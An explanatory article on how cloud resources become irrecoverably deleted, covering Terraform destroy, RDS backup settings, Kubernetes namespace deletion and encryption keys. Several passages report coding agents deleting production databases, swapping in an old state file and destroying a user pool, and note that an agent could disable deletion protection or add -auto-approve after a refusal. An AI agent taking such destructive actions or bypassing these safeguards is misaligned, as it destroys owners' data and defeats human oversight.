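# Irrecoverable Deletion of Cloud Resources: Infrastructure as Code, Encryption Keys and AI Agents

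## What makes a deletion in the cloud irrecoverable?

Cloud computing is the practice of renting servers, storage and databases from a provider that runs them in its own data centres. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud are the largest providers, and smaller ones such as Railway sell simpler hosting to developers who don't want to manage servers. A resource is anything in a customer's account that a request can create or delete, such as a server, a disk, a database, an encryption key or a bucket (a container for stored files). The customer never handles the hardware, so deleting a database takes only a short request over the internet. Whether anyone can recover the database depends on which copies exist, who holds them and how soon somebody notices the deletion.

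### The control plane and its credentials

Such messages go to the control plane, the provider's management interface. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* distinguishes the control plane, which customers use to create, read, update, delete and list resources, from the data plane, which performs a resource's main function. For example, creating a bucket is a control-plane action, while putting a file into it is a data-plane action.

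An engineer can reach the control plane by clicking through a web console, typing commands or writing a program. Many companies prefer infrastructure as code, in which they describe their resources in text files and a tool creates, changes or deletes the real ones to match. Terraform, made by HashiCorp, is the most widely used of these tools. HashiCorp's *What is Infrastructure as Code with Terraform?* explains that Terraform records the real resources in a state file and uses that record to work out which changes to make. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* that the console, the command line and Terraform all call the same provider API (application programming interface, the set of requests that the provider's software accepts).

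Coding agents now make these calls too. A coding agent is a language model that runs commands and calls services in a loop to carry out a task. A popular example is Anthropic's Claude Code, which helps developers write and run code (Fortune, 2026). Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management*, observe that agents act on the same provider state as human operators, and that a plan reaches the provider only as a series of individual calls. When the provider receives a request to delete a disk, it doesn't know why anyone wants the disk deleted or whether the caller has identified the right one.

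The provider checks the caller's credential, which is the password, token or key file that proves who is calling, and the permissions attached to it. Abdelwahab (2026), writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that the company's API runs an operation when an authenticated caller requests it. Railway's broadest token gives access to everything in an account, across every workspace its owner belongs to. On Google Cloud, where customers group resources into projects, a single request to shut down a project acts as a request to delete everything in it. A caller with one broad credential can therefore delete a company's servers, databases and backups in about the time it takes to send the requests.

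### Four conditions for recovery

The glossary entry *backup* from NIST, the US standards institute, defines a backup as "a copy of files and programs made to facilitate recovery if necessary". A snapshot is a copy of a disk or database as it stood at one moment, and it often serves as a backup. Even if the owner made backups, a deletion is recoverable only if a copy still exists, someone can decrypt it, and the owner can reach a person with the authority to restore it, all before the recovery window closes. The recovery window is the time between a deletion and the moment it becomes final.

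In 2014, an intruder got into the AWS control panel of Code Spaces, a company that hosted other companies' source code, and started deleting resources when the company tried to regain control. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Code Spaces Demise Exposes Cloud Security Failings*, the company reported losing all its disk snapshots, storage buckets and machine images, along with some of its servers. What it had regarded as offsite backups were also partly or completely deleted. Code Spaces had no independent copy, which is a backup that the same command, credential or key loss cannot destroy along with the original.

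Replication does not make a deletion recoverable. Google Cloud keeps customer data in several places, but it may also delete that data in several data centres at once. When Google mistakenly deleted the infrastructure of an Australian fund with $124 billion in assets, replication across regions did not stop the deletion. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024), the fund would have lost everything it stored on Google Cloud without a backup held by a third party.

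Destroying an encryption key can make data irrecoverable even when every copy is intact. If a company encrypts a month of nightly backups under one key and someone destroys that key, the files remain but none can be read. Google Cloud deliberately destroys keys as one way of deleting customer data, a technique called cryptographic erasure. Google states that data without its key is unrecoverable even while it remains on Google's backup systems.

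A readable copy is also of little use if the customer can neither restore it nor reach someone who can. When a customer deletes a volume (a disk attached to a service) on Railway, Railway emails a restoration link to the account's address, according to an automated reply in *Postgres DB Recovery* (shawn-gay, 2026). If that address belongs to a developer who has left the customer's company, and nobody else can open the mailbox, the copy will expire before anyone restores it. In other cases, only the provider's staff can restore the copy. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, Grigorev describes buying a more expensive support plan to reach them after a coding agent deleted his production database.

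The last condition is time. Railway's link works for 48 hours, so a team that discovers a Friday evening deletion on Monday morning is too late to use it, even if the right person is available and the copy was intact on Sunday afternoon. Large restorations also take time. Google Cloud's *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete* (2024) gave a rate of roughly 10 million objects (stored files) an hour. At that rate, restoring a billion objects takes about 100 hours, or just over four days, so a team with a seven-day window has less than three days to notice the deletion. Google advised a longer window for very large buckets.

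### From restorable to gone

Most deletions on the large platforms happen in stages. The first is often a soft delete, which hides the resource but lets the owner restore it without help for a fixed time. A purge is the final deletion, which ends this window or skips it. Key Vault, Azure's store for encryption keys and passwords, treats deleting and purging as separate operations with separate permissions, so an employee or agent with permission to delete a key may be unable to destroy it permanently. If nobody intervenes, the service purges the deleted key when the window ends.

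The provider may still have deleted data after the owner can no longer restore it. Google Cloud's published timeline, dated May 2024, starts with an internal recovery period of up to 30 days for some services and some kinds of request. Google generally takes about two months from the request to remove the data from its active systems, and the last backups expire within about six months. Those backups are large combined snapshots of Google's own systems, kept for events such as the loss of a data centre. The timeline limits how long Google holds deleted data, but it does not oblige Google to recover one customer's table from a combined snapshot.

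Deleted data is irrecoverable once no copy exists, or no key exists that can decrypt the remaining copies. How soon that happens can depend on how the deletion was requested. Until late April 2026, Railway customers who deleted a volume in the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to the API.

To its owner, data that only the provider can restore looks much like data that no longer exists. Google Cloud says that once a customer flags data for deletion, it becomes inaccessible and disappears from the customer's interface, even though a grace period may still be running. Grigorev could see in his event log that AWS had made a backup the night before, but he could not open it or tell whether it had been deleted or was only hidden from him. It turned out to be a copy that only AWS staff could see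 and restore. When an agent deleted the production volume that the company PocketOS kept on Railway, Tom's Hardware reported that the provider's first replies pointed to a permanent loss, yet Railway later recovered the data. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had cascaded to the backups and made them look unavailable.

Support staff can also be an unreliable guide to whether a deletion is recoverable. On 13 April 2026 a Railway customer with two volumes deleted the wrong one through the API. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) asked whether even a low-level copy survived, and a Railway employee answered that such a deletion was immediate and permanent. Sixteen days later the company publicly described the "disaster backups" that it keeps offsite whether or not a customer has set up any backups. The thread records no recovery. The employee may have been right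 about that volume, or a copy may have existed that nobody looked for. An owner who is told that a deletion is permanent has good reason to ask quickly whether that includes the provider's own backups.

### Deleting a resource and deleting the data inside it

Someone can destroy a database by deleting the server or disk that holds it, or by logging in to the running database and issuing a command such as DROP DATABASE in SQL, the standard language for databases. The second method leaves the server and disk in place and needs no call to the control plane. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, DROP DATABASE deletes the directory containing the data and cannot be undone, according to the PostgreSQL manual page *DROP DATABASE*.

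Protections on a cloud resource mostly don't stop commands that delete the data inside it. Azure lets administrators put a lock on a resource that overrides every user's permission to delete it. But Microsoft's *Lock your Azure resources to protect your infrastructure* states that locks cover only control-plane operations, so a user can still delete rows from a database on a locked server. Similarly, a lock on a storage account blocks File Shares - Delete, the control-plane request for deleting a shared file folder, but users can still delete the folder with Delete Share, the data-plane request. Microsoft (2017) gave the same warning about DROP DATABASE in a support post, although it added that the customer should be able to restore the dropped database from its server. The restore relies on the database service's own backups.

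A protection may cover less than its name suggests, even against control-plane requests. Deletion protection is a setting that makes a service refuse to delete a resource until someone switches the setting off. According to Google Cloud's *Prevent deletion of an instance*, the setting does not stop anyone from deleting the instance's backups, and it does not protect the instance if someone deletes the whole project.

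*accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* (docrocket-mad, 2026), a Railway customer's forum post from May 2026, reports the loss of a business's bookings, customer records and financial records to an SQL command that removes a group of tables and everything that depends on them. The customer had read how Railway rescued PocketOS and asked for the same check of the disaster backups. Someone without a staff label gave the reply that the forum pinned as the solution. It explained that PocketOS had lost a volume, whereas this customer's volume was intact and a valid query had deleted the data, and that Railway could not roll back single queries.

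That is true, but it leaves open whether there was an offsite copy of the volume made before the command ran, which would have contained the missing tables. The customer's main problem may have been that nobody was willing to look for one. The thread ended with the customer trying to rebuild the tables from the database's log of recent changes.

Someone with a database login can do damage on the same scale as someone with a cloud credential. On 18 February 2025 a company that hosted US government databases fired two brothers during an online meeting. It had already disabled one brother's account, so he failed to get in, but the other's connection still worked. According to the Department of Justice, he locked other users out of a database at about 4:56 p.m. and deleted it, and by 5:52 p.m. he had deleted about 96 databases. He did this by hand, at an average rate of about one every 35 seconds.

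### Configuration and data

Losing everything in a cloud account means losing both configuration and data. Configuration is the arrangement of the system, including which servers exist, how the network connects them, and who may use what. If text files describe that arrangement, Terraform can build it again, and the new servers will do the job of the old ones. Data is what accumulated while the system was running, such as customers' orders or students' homework. Terraform can recreate the database that held the orders, but the new database will be empty. Grigorev rebuilt his network and servers fairly quickly, while still on the phone with AWS, but didn't get the contents of the database back until 24 hours after the deletion.

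Infrastructure code restores only the configuration written in it. Yang and colleagues found in interviews at a major cloud provider that engineers often bypass the code, for instance to fix an outage quickly or try out a setting, and do not always copy the change back into the files. Terraform cannot discover resources created outside it, so a rebuild from the files will omit them. Recovering the data can also leave gaps in the configuration. When a customer restores a deleted Azure key vault, the keys come back, but the role assignments that set who could use them do not and must be recreated.

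## What does terraform destroy delete, and what survives it?

`terraform destroy` deletes every resource that Terraform manages from the current directory and workspace. A workspace is a separate set of records for the same configuration files, so a team can run one copy of its system for testing and another for production. According to HashiCorp's *Terraform workflow for provisioning infrastructure*, the command has the same effect as removing every resource from the configuration and applying the change, but without editing the files. Whether a database's contents can be recovered depends on which backups remain after the database is deleted. That depends on settings in place before the command ran, whether or not anyone had reviewed them.

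### How Terraform works out what to delete

Terraform compares the configuration files, the state file and the real resources. The configuration might contain a block for a server labelled "web", but not the identifier that AWS gave the real machine. The state file records which block corresponds to which machine, such as i-abcd1234 in the example from HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State*. Early prototypes of Terraform had no state file and relied on tags on the real resources, which didn't work well because some resources and some providers don't support tags.

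Before it changes anything, Terraform draws up a plan. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, it reads the current settings of the real resources to update its records, compares the configuration with those records, and proposes actions that would make the resources match the configuration. Terraform treats the configuration as correct. If someone has changed a setting by hand in the web console, Yang and colleagues warn that the next apply overwrites the change.

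According to HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference*, Terraform creates a resource that is in the configuration but not in the state file, and deletes one that is in the state file but not in the configuration. If a resource is in both but its settings differ, Terraform updates it, or deletes and recreates it if the provider cannot update a changed setting.

HashiCorp's *terraform destroy command* describes `terraform destroy` as an alias for `terraform apply -destroy`. In this mode, Terraform plans for an empty state file, so it proposes to delete everything the file lists. Running `terraform plan -destroy` shows the proposed deletions without carrying them out.

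The order of the deletions matters because a provider may refuse to delete a resource that others still need. For example, AWS won't delete a virtual network that still has subnets. HashiCorp's *Dependency Graph* explains that Terraform builds a graph of dependencies from the references between blocks, such as when a database's block names the subnets it should run in. Terraform creates resources in the order of these dependencies and deletes them in reverse. In a simple web application, it would delete the web server first, then the database that the server connects to, then the subnets and finally the network. By default, it works on up to ten resources at once. The state file keeps a copy of the latest dependencies, so Terraform can still work out the order after somebody has deleted the configuration.

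This order makes it harder to save data by interrupting a mistaken destroy. Few resources depend on a database and many depend on a network, so Terraform deletes the database early and the network, which is easy to rebuild, last. If the command fails or somebody stops it halfway, Terraform does not restore what it has already deleted.

### A missing, old or wrong state file

The command `terraform destroy` sends a deletion request for every resource in the state file, even if the engineer meant to delete only ten test servers. According to HashiCorp's *State*, Terraform by default stores this file on the computer where someone ran it, with a single backup of the previous version. The file is therefore easy to lose or to leave behind on an old laptop.

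If the state file is missing, terraform destroy has nothing to delete and the real servers keep running. An ordinary terraform apply causes more trouble, because Terraform finds no record of the existing resources and proposes to create everything again. The team may end up with a second network and a second set of servers, which somebody then has to remove. *Thinking of using AI with Terraform?* (Agunbiade, 2026) describes such a cleanup at DataTalks.Club, the course platform where Grigorev lost his production database. During the cleanup, a coding agent replaced the current state file with an older one that listed the production system.

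With an old state file, Terraform refreshes the settings of the resources listed in the file but does not add resources created since. If an engineer runs a destroy in May with a state file from March, Terraform leaves a database created in April but deletes a server that was a test machine in March and now handles real customers. Engineers with large systems often skip the refresh with the option `-refresh=false`, because querying every resource takes too long. Terraform then assumes the stored settings are current, and HashiCorp warns that the resulting plan may be incomplete or incorrect.

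The configuration files don't protect against using the wrong state file. Terraform plans to delete resources that are in the state file but no longer in the configuration, which HashiCorp calls "orphans". Running an ordinary apply in an almost empty directory, with production's state file in place, therefore produces a plan to delete production. Two state files can also list the same resource, for instance because two teams have each imported a shared network. Either team's destroy then includes the network that the other team relies on.

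HashiCorp recommends keeping the state file in shared remote storage, with a lock that stops two people from running Terraform on it at once. It also recommends splitting a very large configuration into smaller ones. An application's configuration can look up a network that another configuration manages, so destroying the application leaves the network in place. The `-target` option aims a destroy at one named resource, but Terraform also includes resources that depend on it, so a destroy aimed at a network can also delete the database inside it.

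To stop managing a resource without deleting it, an engineer can run `terraform state rm`, which removes its entry from Terraform's state and leaves the real resource running. The newer setting `destroy = false` does the same from within the configuration. Later runs of `terraform destroy` will not delete the resource, so somebody has to remember that it exists and delete it by hand when the company no longer needs it.

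### When an ordinary apply deletes

An ordinary `terraform apply` can also delete a database that nobody asked to delete. When a changed setting forces Terraform to replace a resource, by default it deletes the old one before creating the new one, which has none of the old contents. The `create_before_destroy` option reverses the order, which can shorten the interruption but does not copy any data.

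In *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues asked four early AI agents to change an Azure virtual machine from "standard" to "spot", a cheaper type that Azure can reclaim when it needs the capacity. This change requires a new machine. The agent that used Terraform outperformed the others because it only had to edit one attribute, and Terraform handled the deletion and rebuilding. The agents that used the command line, Python or the web console had to save an image of the old machine, delete the machine and build a new one from the image, but they failed to save the image. Someone could also have used that image to recover the old machine, and Terraform doesn't save one during a one-line edit unless the configuration specifies it.

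Other small changes can have the same result. If an engineer renames a block, Terraform can't match it to the existing entry in the state file, so it plans to delete the old resource and create another. A "moved" block in the configuration prevents this by linking the two names. A change made by hand in the console can also lead to a replacement if the provider cannot reverse it on the live resource.

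Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, describe a case in which a replacement destroyed user accounts. The case, from a dataset of 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents, is one of the few in which they rated the damage hard to reverse. The developer wanted to let people log in without a password. The application kept its accounts in a Terraform-managed user pool, a directory of users in AWS's sign-in service Cognito.

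The agent changed the pool's configuration in a way that made Terraform replace the pool, and the developer reported that this had destroyed the existing user data. The agent then changed the configuration again, and the developer concluded from an error that the new changes would have deleted the pool a second time. The agent replied, "I need to STOP touching the User Pool configuration entirely." The developer reverted the code, had to recover the state by hand, and told the agent to plan a safe recovery instead of making more changes.

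Tang and colleagues do not report which attribute forced the replacement or whether anyone recovered the accounts. They classify the episode as a breach of an explicit constraint, but also write that the agent should have inferred the constraint once the data loss was visible. The "explicit" classification fits the first deletion poorly, because a developer who asks for a new way to log in is unlikely to add that the existing accounts must survive.

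A careful reader of the plan could have caught the deletion. Terraform prints that a resource "must be replaced" and marks the attribute responsible with "forces replacement". The summary line counts a replacement as one resource to add and one to destroy. The plan does not show how many user accounts or orders the old resource contains, so the reader has to know that already.

### Which backups outlive a database

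Amazon RDS, AWS's managed database service, keeps two kinds of backup. Automated backups consist of regular snapshots and transaction logs, which let the owner restore the database to a chosen moment in a recent period, such as the last seven days. Manual snapshots are copies that somebody requested. When someone deletes the database, RDS keeps the manual snapshots but by default removes the automated backups immediately afterwards, according to AWS's *DeleteDBInstance*. In the AWS provider for Terraform, the plug-in through which Terraform calls AWS, the `delete_automated_backups` setting has the same default.

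If the owner has changed that setting to false, RDS keeps the automated backups for the retention period in force when the database was deleted. If that period is seven days, the owner has about a week to notice the loss. AWS's *Retaining automated backups* strongly suggests taking a final snapshot as well, because retained backups eventually expire and a final snapshot does not. AWS does not offer retention for Multi-AZ DB clusters, which spread a database over several data centres. Retention also doesn't protect against a second mistake, because a single command, given in AWS's *Deleting retained automated backups*, deletes the retained backups.

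Automated backups sometimes survive even with the default setting. According to AWS's *Deleting a DB instance*, RDS keeps any that it has replicated to another Region (a separate geographical group of data centres). AWS Backup, a separate service, can also block their deletion. In Broadcom's *Deleting RDS DB Instance fails with "NoDeleteAutomatedBackups must be specified"*, AWS rejected a request that would have removed the automated backups while AWS Backup still had a recovery point for the database. AWS's *deleteAutomatedBackups* describes a similar exception for database clusters when an AWS Backup policy includes a rule for point-in-time restores.

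By default, RDS makes a copy of a database, called a final snapshot, just before deleting it, but the caller has to supply a name for the snapshot. If a Terraform configuration neither names the snapshot nor skips it, the deletion fails. FixGraph's *Terraform ignores skip_final_snapshot so it's impossible to delete rds db instance* (2026) reproduces an old bug report from a Terraform 0.6.9 user who got this error, added the name, and got the error again. The likely reason is that Terraform deletes a resource according to the settings in the state file, so a new setting has no effect until an apply has recorded it there. Similarly, if an engineer changes delete_automated_backups to false in the same edit that forces a replacement, Terraform may still use the old setting and delete the old database's automated backups along with it.

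The quickest way past the error is to set skip_final_snapshot to true. The basic example in OpenFabr's copy of the AWS provider documentation skips the final snapshot, and so does the sample request in AWS's API reference. If a person or coding agent copies these examples, deleting the database leaves no final snapshot.

RDS cannot take a final snapshot of a database whose status is "failed", so the owner can delete it only by skipping the snapshot. Deletion also fails if another snapshot already has the name chosen for the final one. A team that repeatedly destroys and rebuilds the same database with a fixed snapshot name in its configuration will get this error on the second destroy, and may decide to switch the final snapshot off.

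When no backup is left, AWS advises contacting its support staff immediately, because recovery "might be possible for up to six days" after the deletion request. This recovery isn't guaranteed, so it is a poor substitute for a snapshot.

### Settings that stop or delay a destroy

Snapshots and retained backups limit the damage after a deletion, while settings such as deletion protection are meant to prevent it. AWS turns deletion protection on by default for databases created in its web console, but Sourcery's *Data loss vulnerability from disabled deletion protection on RDS instances* points out that it is off by default for databases created through Terraform.

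Deletion protection applies only to the database. AWS rejects the deletion only when Terraform requests it, and by then Terraform may already have deleted the web servers. Anyone with permission to change the database's settings can switch the protection off with one request, without causing an interruption. A coding agent with that permission can therefore switch it off after a refusal and try again.

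Terraform's own setting, prevent_destroy, takes effect earlier. It is off unless someone adds it to a resource's block. When it is on, Terraform rejects any plan that would delete or replace the resource before deleting anything else, so a single protected database blocks the whole destroy. HashiCorp advises using the setting sparingly because it also makes some ordinary changes impossible. Its value must be a literal true or false in the configuration, so a team cannot use a variable to turn it on for production and off for testing.

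Terraform does not record prevent_destroy in the state file, which is the setting's main weakness. If someone removes the database's whole block from the configuration, the setting goes with it, and the next apply deletes the database. An engineer tidying up old files could do this without noticing the protection. The setting also has no effect on deletions outside Terraform. AWS has no record of it, so anyone with the right permissions can delete the database through the console.

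Pulumi, another infrastructure-as-code tool, has an equivalent setting called protect, which is also off by default. Unlike Terraform, Pulumi stores this setting in its state, so if someone deletes a protected resource's code from the program, Pulumi reports an error instead of deleting the real resource. The user first has to remove the protection in a separate step.

CloudFormation, AWS's own infrastructure-as-code service, has a DeletionPolicy setting that can be Delete, Retain or Snapshot. Most resources default to Delete, but a standalone RDS database defaults to Snapshot, which is safer than skipping the snapshot. A separate setting, UpdateReplacePolicy, covers replacements. A team that sets DeletionPolicy to Retain but leaves UpdateReplacePolicy unset can still lose a database when a changed property forces CloudFormation to replace it.

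The last barrier is the confirmation prompt, which Terraform shows before both an apply and a destroy unless the user adds the option -auto-approve. HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* warns that this option covers destructive operations too, and recommends reviewing a plan first. A saved plan also runs without a prompt, because Terraform treats passing it the plan file as approval. If someone has reviewed the saved plan, this can be safer than approving a fresh one, because Terraform carries out exactly the changes they reviewed. The option -input=false turns off all prompts, but Terraform then treats the operation as unapproved and it fails.

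The prompt helps only if the person answering it recognises the resources on the list. Someone who believes the state file covers temporary duplicates is likely to type "yes". A coding agent with terminal access can also skip the prompt by adding `-auto-approve`, unless the software around it blocks that option.

### A worked example

Suppose an online shop manages a network and an RDS database of orders in one Terraform configuration. RDS keeps automated backups for seven days. On 1 June an engineer takes a manual snapshot in the AWS console. At noon on 20 June, someone runs terraform destroy with the production state file and approves the plan. The table lists what survives under different settings, all of which an earlier apply recorded.

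| Database settings | Network | Database | Automated backups | Snapshots left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All defaults, with no name for a final snapshot | Remains | Remains, because the deletion fails | Remain | 1 June |
| Defaults, with a name for the final snapshot | Gone | Gone | Gone at once | 1 June and 20 June |
| Final snapshot skipped | Gone | Gone | Gone at once | 1 June |
| Final snapshot named and automated backups retained | Gone | Gone | Remain until about 27 June | 1 June and 20 June |
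| Deletion protection or prevent_destroy switched on | Remains | Remains | Remain | 1 June |

With the default settings, the command fails with an error and does not delete the database. The network also remains because the database depends on it, although Terraform may delete parts that the database does not use. If the person who sees the error chooses to skip the final snapshot and runs the command again, that deletes the database. The shop then has only the snapshot from 1 June and has lost 19 days of orders, unless AWS support can find another copy.

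A final snapshot preserves the orders up to the deletion, along with any earlier damage. If a faulty program had overwritten the shop's prices on 19 June, the snapshot from 20 June would contain the wrong prices. With retained automated backups, the shop could restore the database to just before the program ran, as long as it did so within the week.

The snapshot from 1 June survives because the engineer made it outside Terraform. Terraform can also manage snapshots, and if the configuration had included this one, the state file would have listed it and the destroy would have deleted it along with the database. The snapshot is in the same AWS account as the database, so it is not an independent copy.

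Running terraform apply again would recreate the shop with an empty database. To get the orders back, the engineer can either name the snapshot in the configuration before the apply, so that RDS creates the new database from it, or restore the snapshot by hand and import the resulting database into the state file. Without that import, Terraform has no record of the restored database, and the next apply will propose to create another one.

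## What is lost when a Kubernetes namespace is deleted?

Deleting a Kubernetes namespace deletes every program, setting and password in it, and usually the disks that hold the programs' data. Kubernetes is a system that runs applications across a group of machines called a cluster. Many companies create the cluster with Terraform and then use Kubernetes to manage what runs on it. A deletion inside the cluster doesn't go through Terraform, so Terraform settings such as `prevent_destroy` don't stop it.

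### Namespaces, volumes and claims

An engineer describes an application in text files called manifests, and Kubernetes creates objects that match them. A pod, for example, represents a running copy of a program, and a Secret holds a password or key. Most objects belong to a namespace, a named section of the cluster. Kubernetes' *Share a Cluster with Namespaces* gives the example of an organisation that keeps development and production in two namespaces of one cluster. In that arrangement, the commands for clearing out a test system and deleting production differ by one word.

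Pods are temporary, so a database has to keep its files on a disk that outlasts them. Kubernetes represents this disk as a persistent volume. An application requests a volume of a certain size through a claim. The claim belongs to the application's namespace, but the volume belongs to the whole cluster. According to Kubernetes' *Persistent Volumes*, if no existing volume fits a claim, Kubernetes can create one using the settings in a storage class. Terraform's state file does not list the new disk, because Terraform did not create it.

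### From the command to the disk

An engineer can delete a namespace called "shop" with Kubernetes' command-line tool, kubectl, by typing `kubectl delete namespace shop`. Unlike Terraform, kubectl doesn't ask for confirmation by default. bnerd's *Deletion & Cleanup*, a guide to a program that manages the file-sharing software Nextcloud on Kubernetes, warns administrators about the missing prompt and gives them a checklist to go through first.

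Kubernetes marks the namespace as "Terminating" and accepts no new objects in it. Nobody can then cancel the deletion. Kubernetes' *Finalizers* states that once someone requests an object's deletion, the object cannot be resurrected and the only option is to make a new, similar one.

A controller (a program that keeps the cluster in its intended state) then deletes the namespace's contents. *KEP-5080* (2024), Kubernetes' design document for the current procedure, specifies that Kubernetes deletes all the pods, waits for them to stop, and then deletes everything else in no particular order. This became a stable feature in version 1.34, in 2025. Before that, the order was partly random, and InfoQ (2025) reported that Kubernetes could delete a pod's network restrictions while the pod was still running. The new order closes that security gap but does not preserve data.

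Some objects carry finalizers, markers that make Kubernetes wait for a condition or a clean-up task before it removes the object. A claim has a finalizer that blocks its removal while a pod is using the claim. If someone deletes only the claim of a running database, the claim stays until the database's pod stops, which may leave time to copy the data. If someone deletes the whole namespace, Kubernetes also stops the pods, so the finalizer delays the loss only briefly.

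Once the claim is gone, Kubernetes marks the volume as "Released" and checks its reclaim policy, which determines whether the real disk is deleted or kept. The volume is outside the namespace, so an administrator can still change its policy while the pods are shutting down. Kubernetes' *KEP-2644* (2021) shows that the controller acts on the policy only after the claim is gone, so a change made before then should save the disk. The administrator has little time, since bnerd says a namespace usually finishes terminating within a few minutes.

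A namespace can also get stuck during deletion. According to Google Cloud, it stays in the Terminating state until Kubernetes has deleted everything in it and cleared all the finalizers. Engineers sometimes remove the finalizers by hand to force the deletion, but the Kubernetes project advises against this because it skips the clean-up. With bnerd's program, skipping the clean-up can leave behind a storage bucket that no program manages any more.

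Data in a namespace stuck in deletion can still be lost. A bug in bnerd's program left some Nextcloud deletions hanging indefinitely. Version 0.20.0 fixed the bug, so after the upgrade those deletions resumed and permanently deleted the buckets. bnerd told administrators to decide before upgrading whether they might still need the data.

### Delete or Retain

The reclaim policy is normally Delete or Retain. Under Delete, Kubernetes removes both the volume object and the underlying disk. Delete is the default for dynamically created volumes, so a team that has never checked the setting will probably lose its disks along with the namespace. Some providers use a different default, and Catalyst Cloud's *Persistent volume retention* lists Retain as the default, to prevent accidental removal.

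Under the Retain policy, the volume object and the disk both remain. Kubernetes' *Change the Reclaim Policy of a PersistentVolume* says an administrator can then recover all the data manually. Kubernetes won't give the volume to another claim, because the previous owner's data is still on it. To reuse it, the administrator removes the volume's reference to the old claim and creates a new claim that names the volume.

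A new volume takes its policy from its storage class. One command can switch an existing volume to Retain, but someone has to run it for each volume before anything is deleted. Retained disks continue to cost money, and an engineer looking for savings may mistake a disk with no application attached for rubbish. Retain doesn't prevent the engineer from deleting it through the cloud provider's console.

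Deleting an entire cluster can destroy less data than deleting one namespace. On Catalyst Cloud, if a customer removes a cluster without first deleting the claims, the disks remain regardless of their reclaim policy. Kubernetes applies the policy when it processes the release of a claim, which can't happen once the cluster is gone. Emptying the namespaces before removing the cluster therefore triggers deletions that removing the cluster alone would not.

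### The change in version 1.33

Until recently, even under the Delete policy, Kubernetes left the real disk behind if someone deleted a volume object before its claim. Kubernetes' *Prevent PersistentVolume Leaks When Deleting out of Order* demonstrates this on an older cluster. The volume stays in the Terminating state until the claim is deleted, then disappears from Kubernetes, but the disk still exists and somebody has to remove it by hand.

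This happened because Kubernetes skipped deleting the disk if the volume object was already marked for deletion, on the wrong assumption that another process was handling it. In some cases the volume object had already disappeared, and Kubernetes stopped when it couldn't find it.

The fix adds a finalizer that keeps the volume object until the storage system has deleted the disk. It has been on by default since version 1.31 and became stable in version 1.33, in 2025. Kubernetes' *Prevent PersistentVolume Leaks When Deleting out of Order graduates to GA* says Kubernetes now reliably follows the Delete policy whether the volume or its claim is deleted first, provided the cluster also runs a recent enough version of the component that creates and deletes disks. The fix does not cover volumes that an administrator set up by hand with Kubernetes' older, built-in storage drivers.

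Companies no longer pay for forgotten disks, but they also can no longer fall back on them to recover data. KEP-2644 lists this as the main risk of the change, because some users might expect the disk to survive. The change doesn't affect ordinary namespace deletion, which removes the claims and leaves the volumes to their reclaim policies. But a clean-up script that deletes the volumes before the namespace, which left the disks intact on an old cluster, destroys them on a current one.

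Kubernetes adds the finalizer to existing volumes as well as new ones, so disks created before an upgrade also lose their protection when the cluster is upgraded.

### What Git, etcd and snapshots can restore

Many teams keep their manifests in Git, a system for storing text files and their history. After a namespace is deleted, they can apply the manifests again and the applications will start, but this won't restore the applications' data. A manifest only specifies that the database needs a disk of a certain size, so Kubernetes provides a new, empty one, even if the old disk survived under Retain, unless someone has reconnected the old volume first.

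The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts the Kubernetes project, demonstrated this in a laboratory test published in *Kubernetes disaster recovery guidance from three reproducible failure scenarios* (2026). The test application was a PostgreSQL database with four known rows. After the production cluster was switched off, a second cluster rebuilt the application from Git. Every status indicator was green and the database was running, but a query returned an error because the table did not exist. A team that trusted the indicators might let customers back in, and would then have to merge their new orders with the old ones once those were restored.

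CNCF also deleted the application's namespace, including the claim, and restored it from a backup stored outside the cluster. The same four rows came back in about two minutes. The backup held only 48 megabytes, so that time is a poor guide to how long a large database would take, but the test shows that a deleted namespace can be recovered from an independent copy.

Kubernetes stores all of a cluster's objects in a database called etcd. A backup of etcd contains the namespace, its claims and its Secrets, but according to the documentation for OKD, a distribution of Kubernetes, it never contains the data in persistent volumes. If Kubernetes has already deleted a disk, restoring etcd brings back a volume object that refers to a missing disk.

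Restoring etcd also affects everyone on the cluster. The Kubernetes documentation tells administrators to stop every API server (the programs that receive requests to the cluster) before restoring. The restore also returns all the other namespaces to their state at the time of the backup. OKD's documentation warns that in extreme cases the cluster can lose track of persistent volumes.

Deleting a namespace can also delete volume snapshots. According to Kubernetes' *Volume Snapshots*, a snapshot has two objects, much like a claim and a volume. The VolumeSnapshot is a user's request and belongs to the namespace, while the VolumeSnapshotContent represents the actual snapshot and belongs to the cluster. Deleting the namespace deletes the VolumeSnapshot, and a deletion policy determines whether the actual snapshot is deleted too.

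A snapshot's deletion policy is separate from the disk's reclaim policy, so a team that has set its volumes to Retain may still lose its snapshots. An administrator has to choose Delete or Retain when creating a snapshot class, the group of settings that new snapshots follow. The examples in Kubernetes' *Volume Snapshot Classes* all use Delete, so anyone who copies them will lose their snapshots when the namespace is deleted.

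Surviving snapshots may also be inconsistent with each other if the application uses several volumes. CNCF wrote matching orders and payments to two volumes and took a snapshot of each, five seconds apart. Both snapshots succeeded, but the restored data contained 25 payments with no matching order. Group snapshots, which capture several volumes at the same moment, became generally available in Kubernetes 1.36. As of mid-2026, most of the major cloud storage drivers that CNCF checked did not support them.

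### When the namespace holds the key to its own data

If an application encrypts its data with a key stored in a Secret in the namespace, deleting the namespace deletes the key. The data on a surviving disk then can't be decrypted unless someone has another copy of the key. Losing a database password is different because an administrator with access to the disk can usually reset it.

OpenBao, an open-source store for passwords and keys, encrypts everything it holds and needs an "unseal key" to read it. The developer dc-tec publishes an operator for OpenBao, a program that runs it on Kubernetes and automates its upkeep. In one set-up, the operator generates a 32-byte unseal key and, according to dc-tec, stores it in a Kubernetes Secret. The Secret is in the same namespace as the OpenBao installation.

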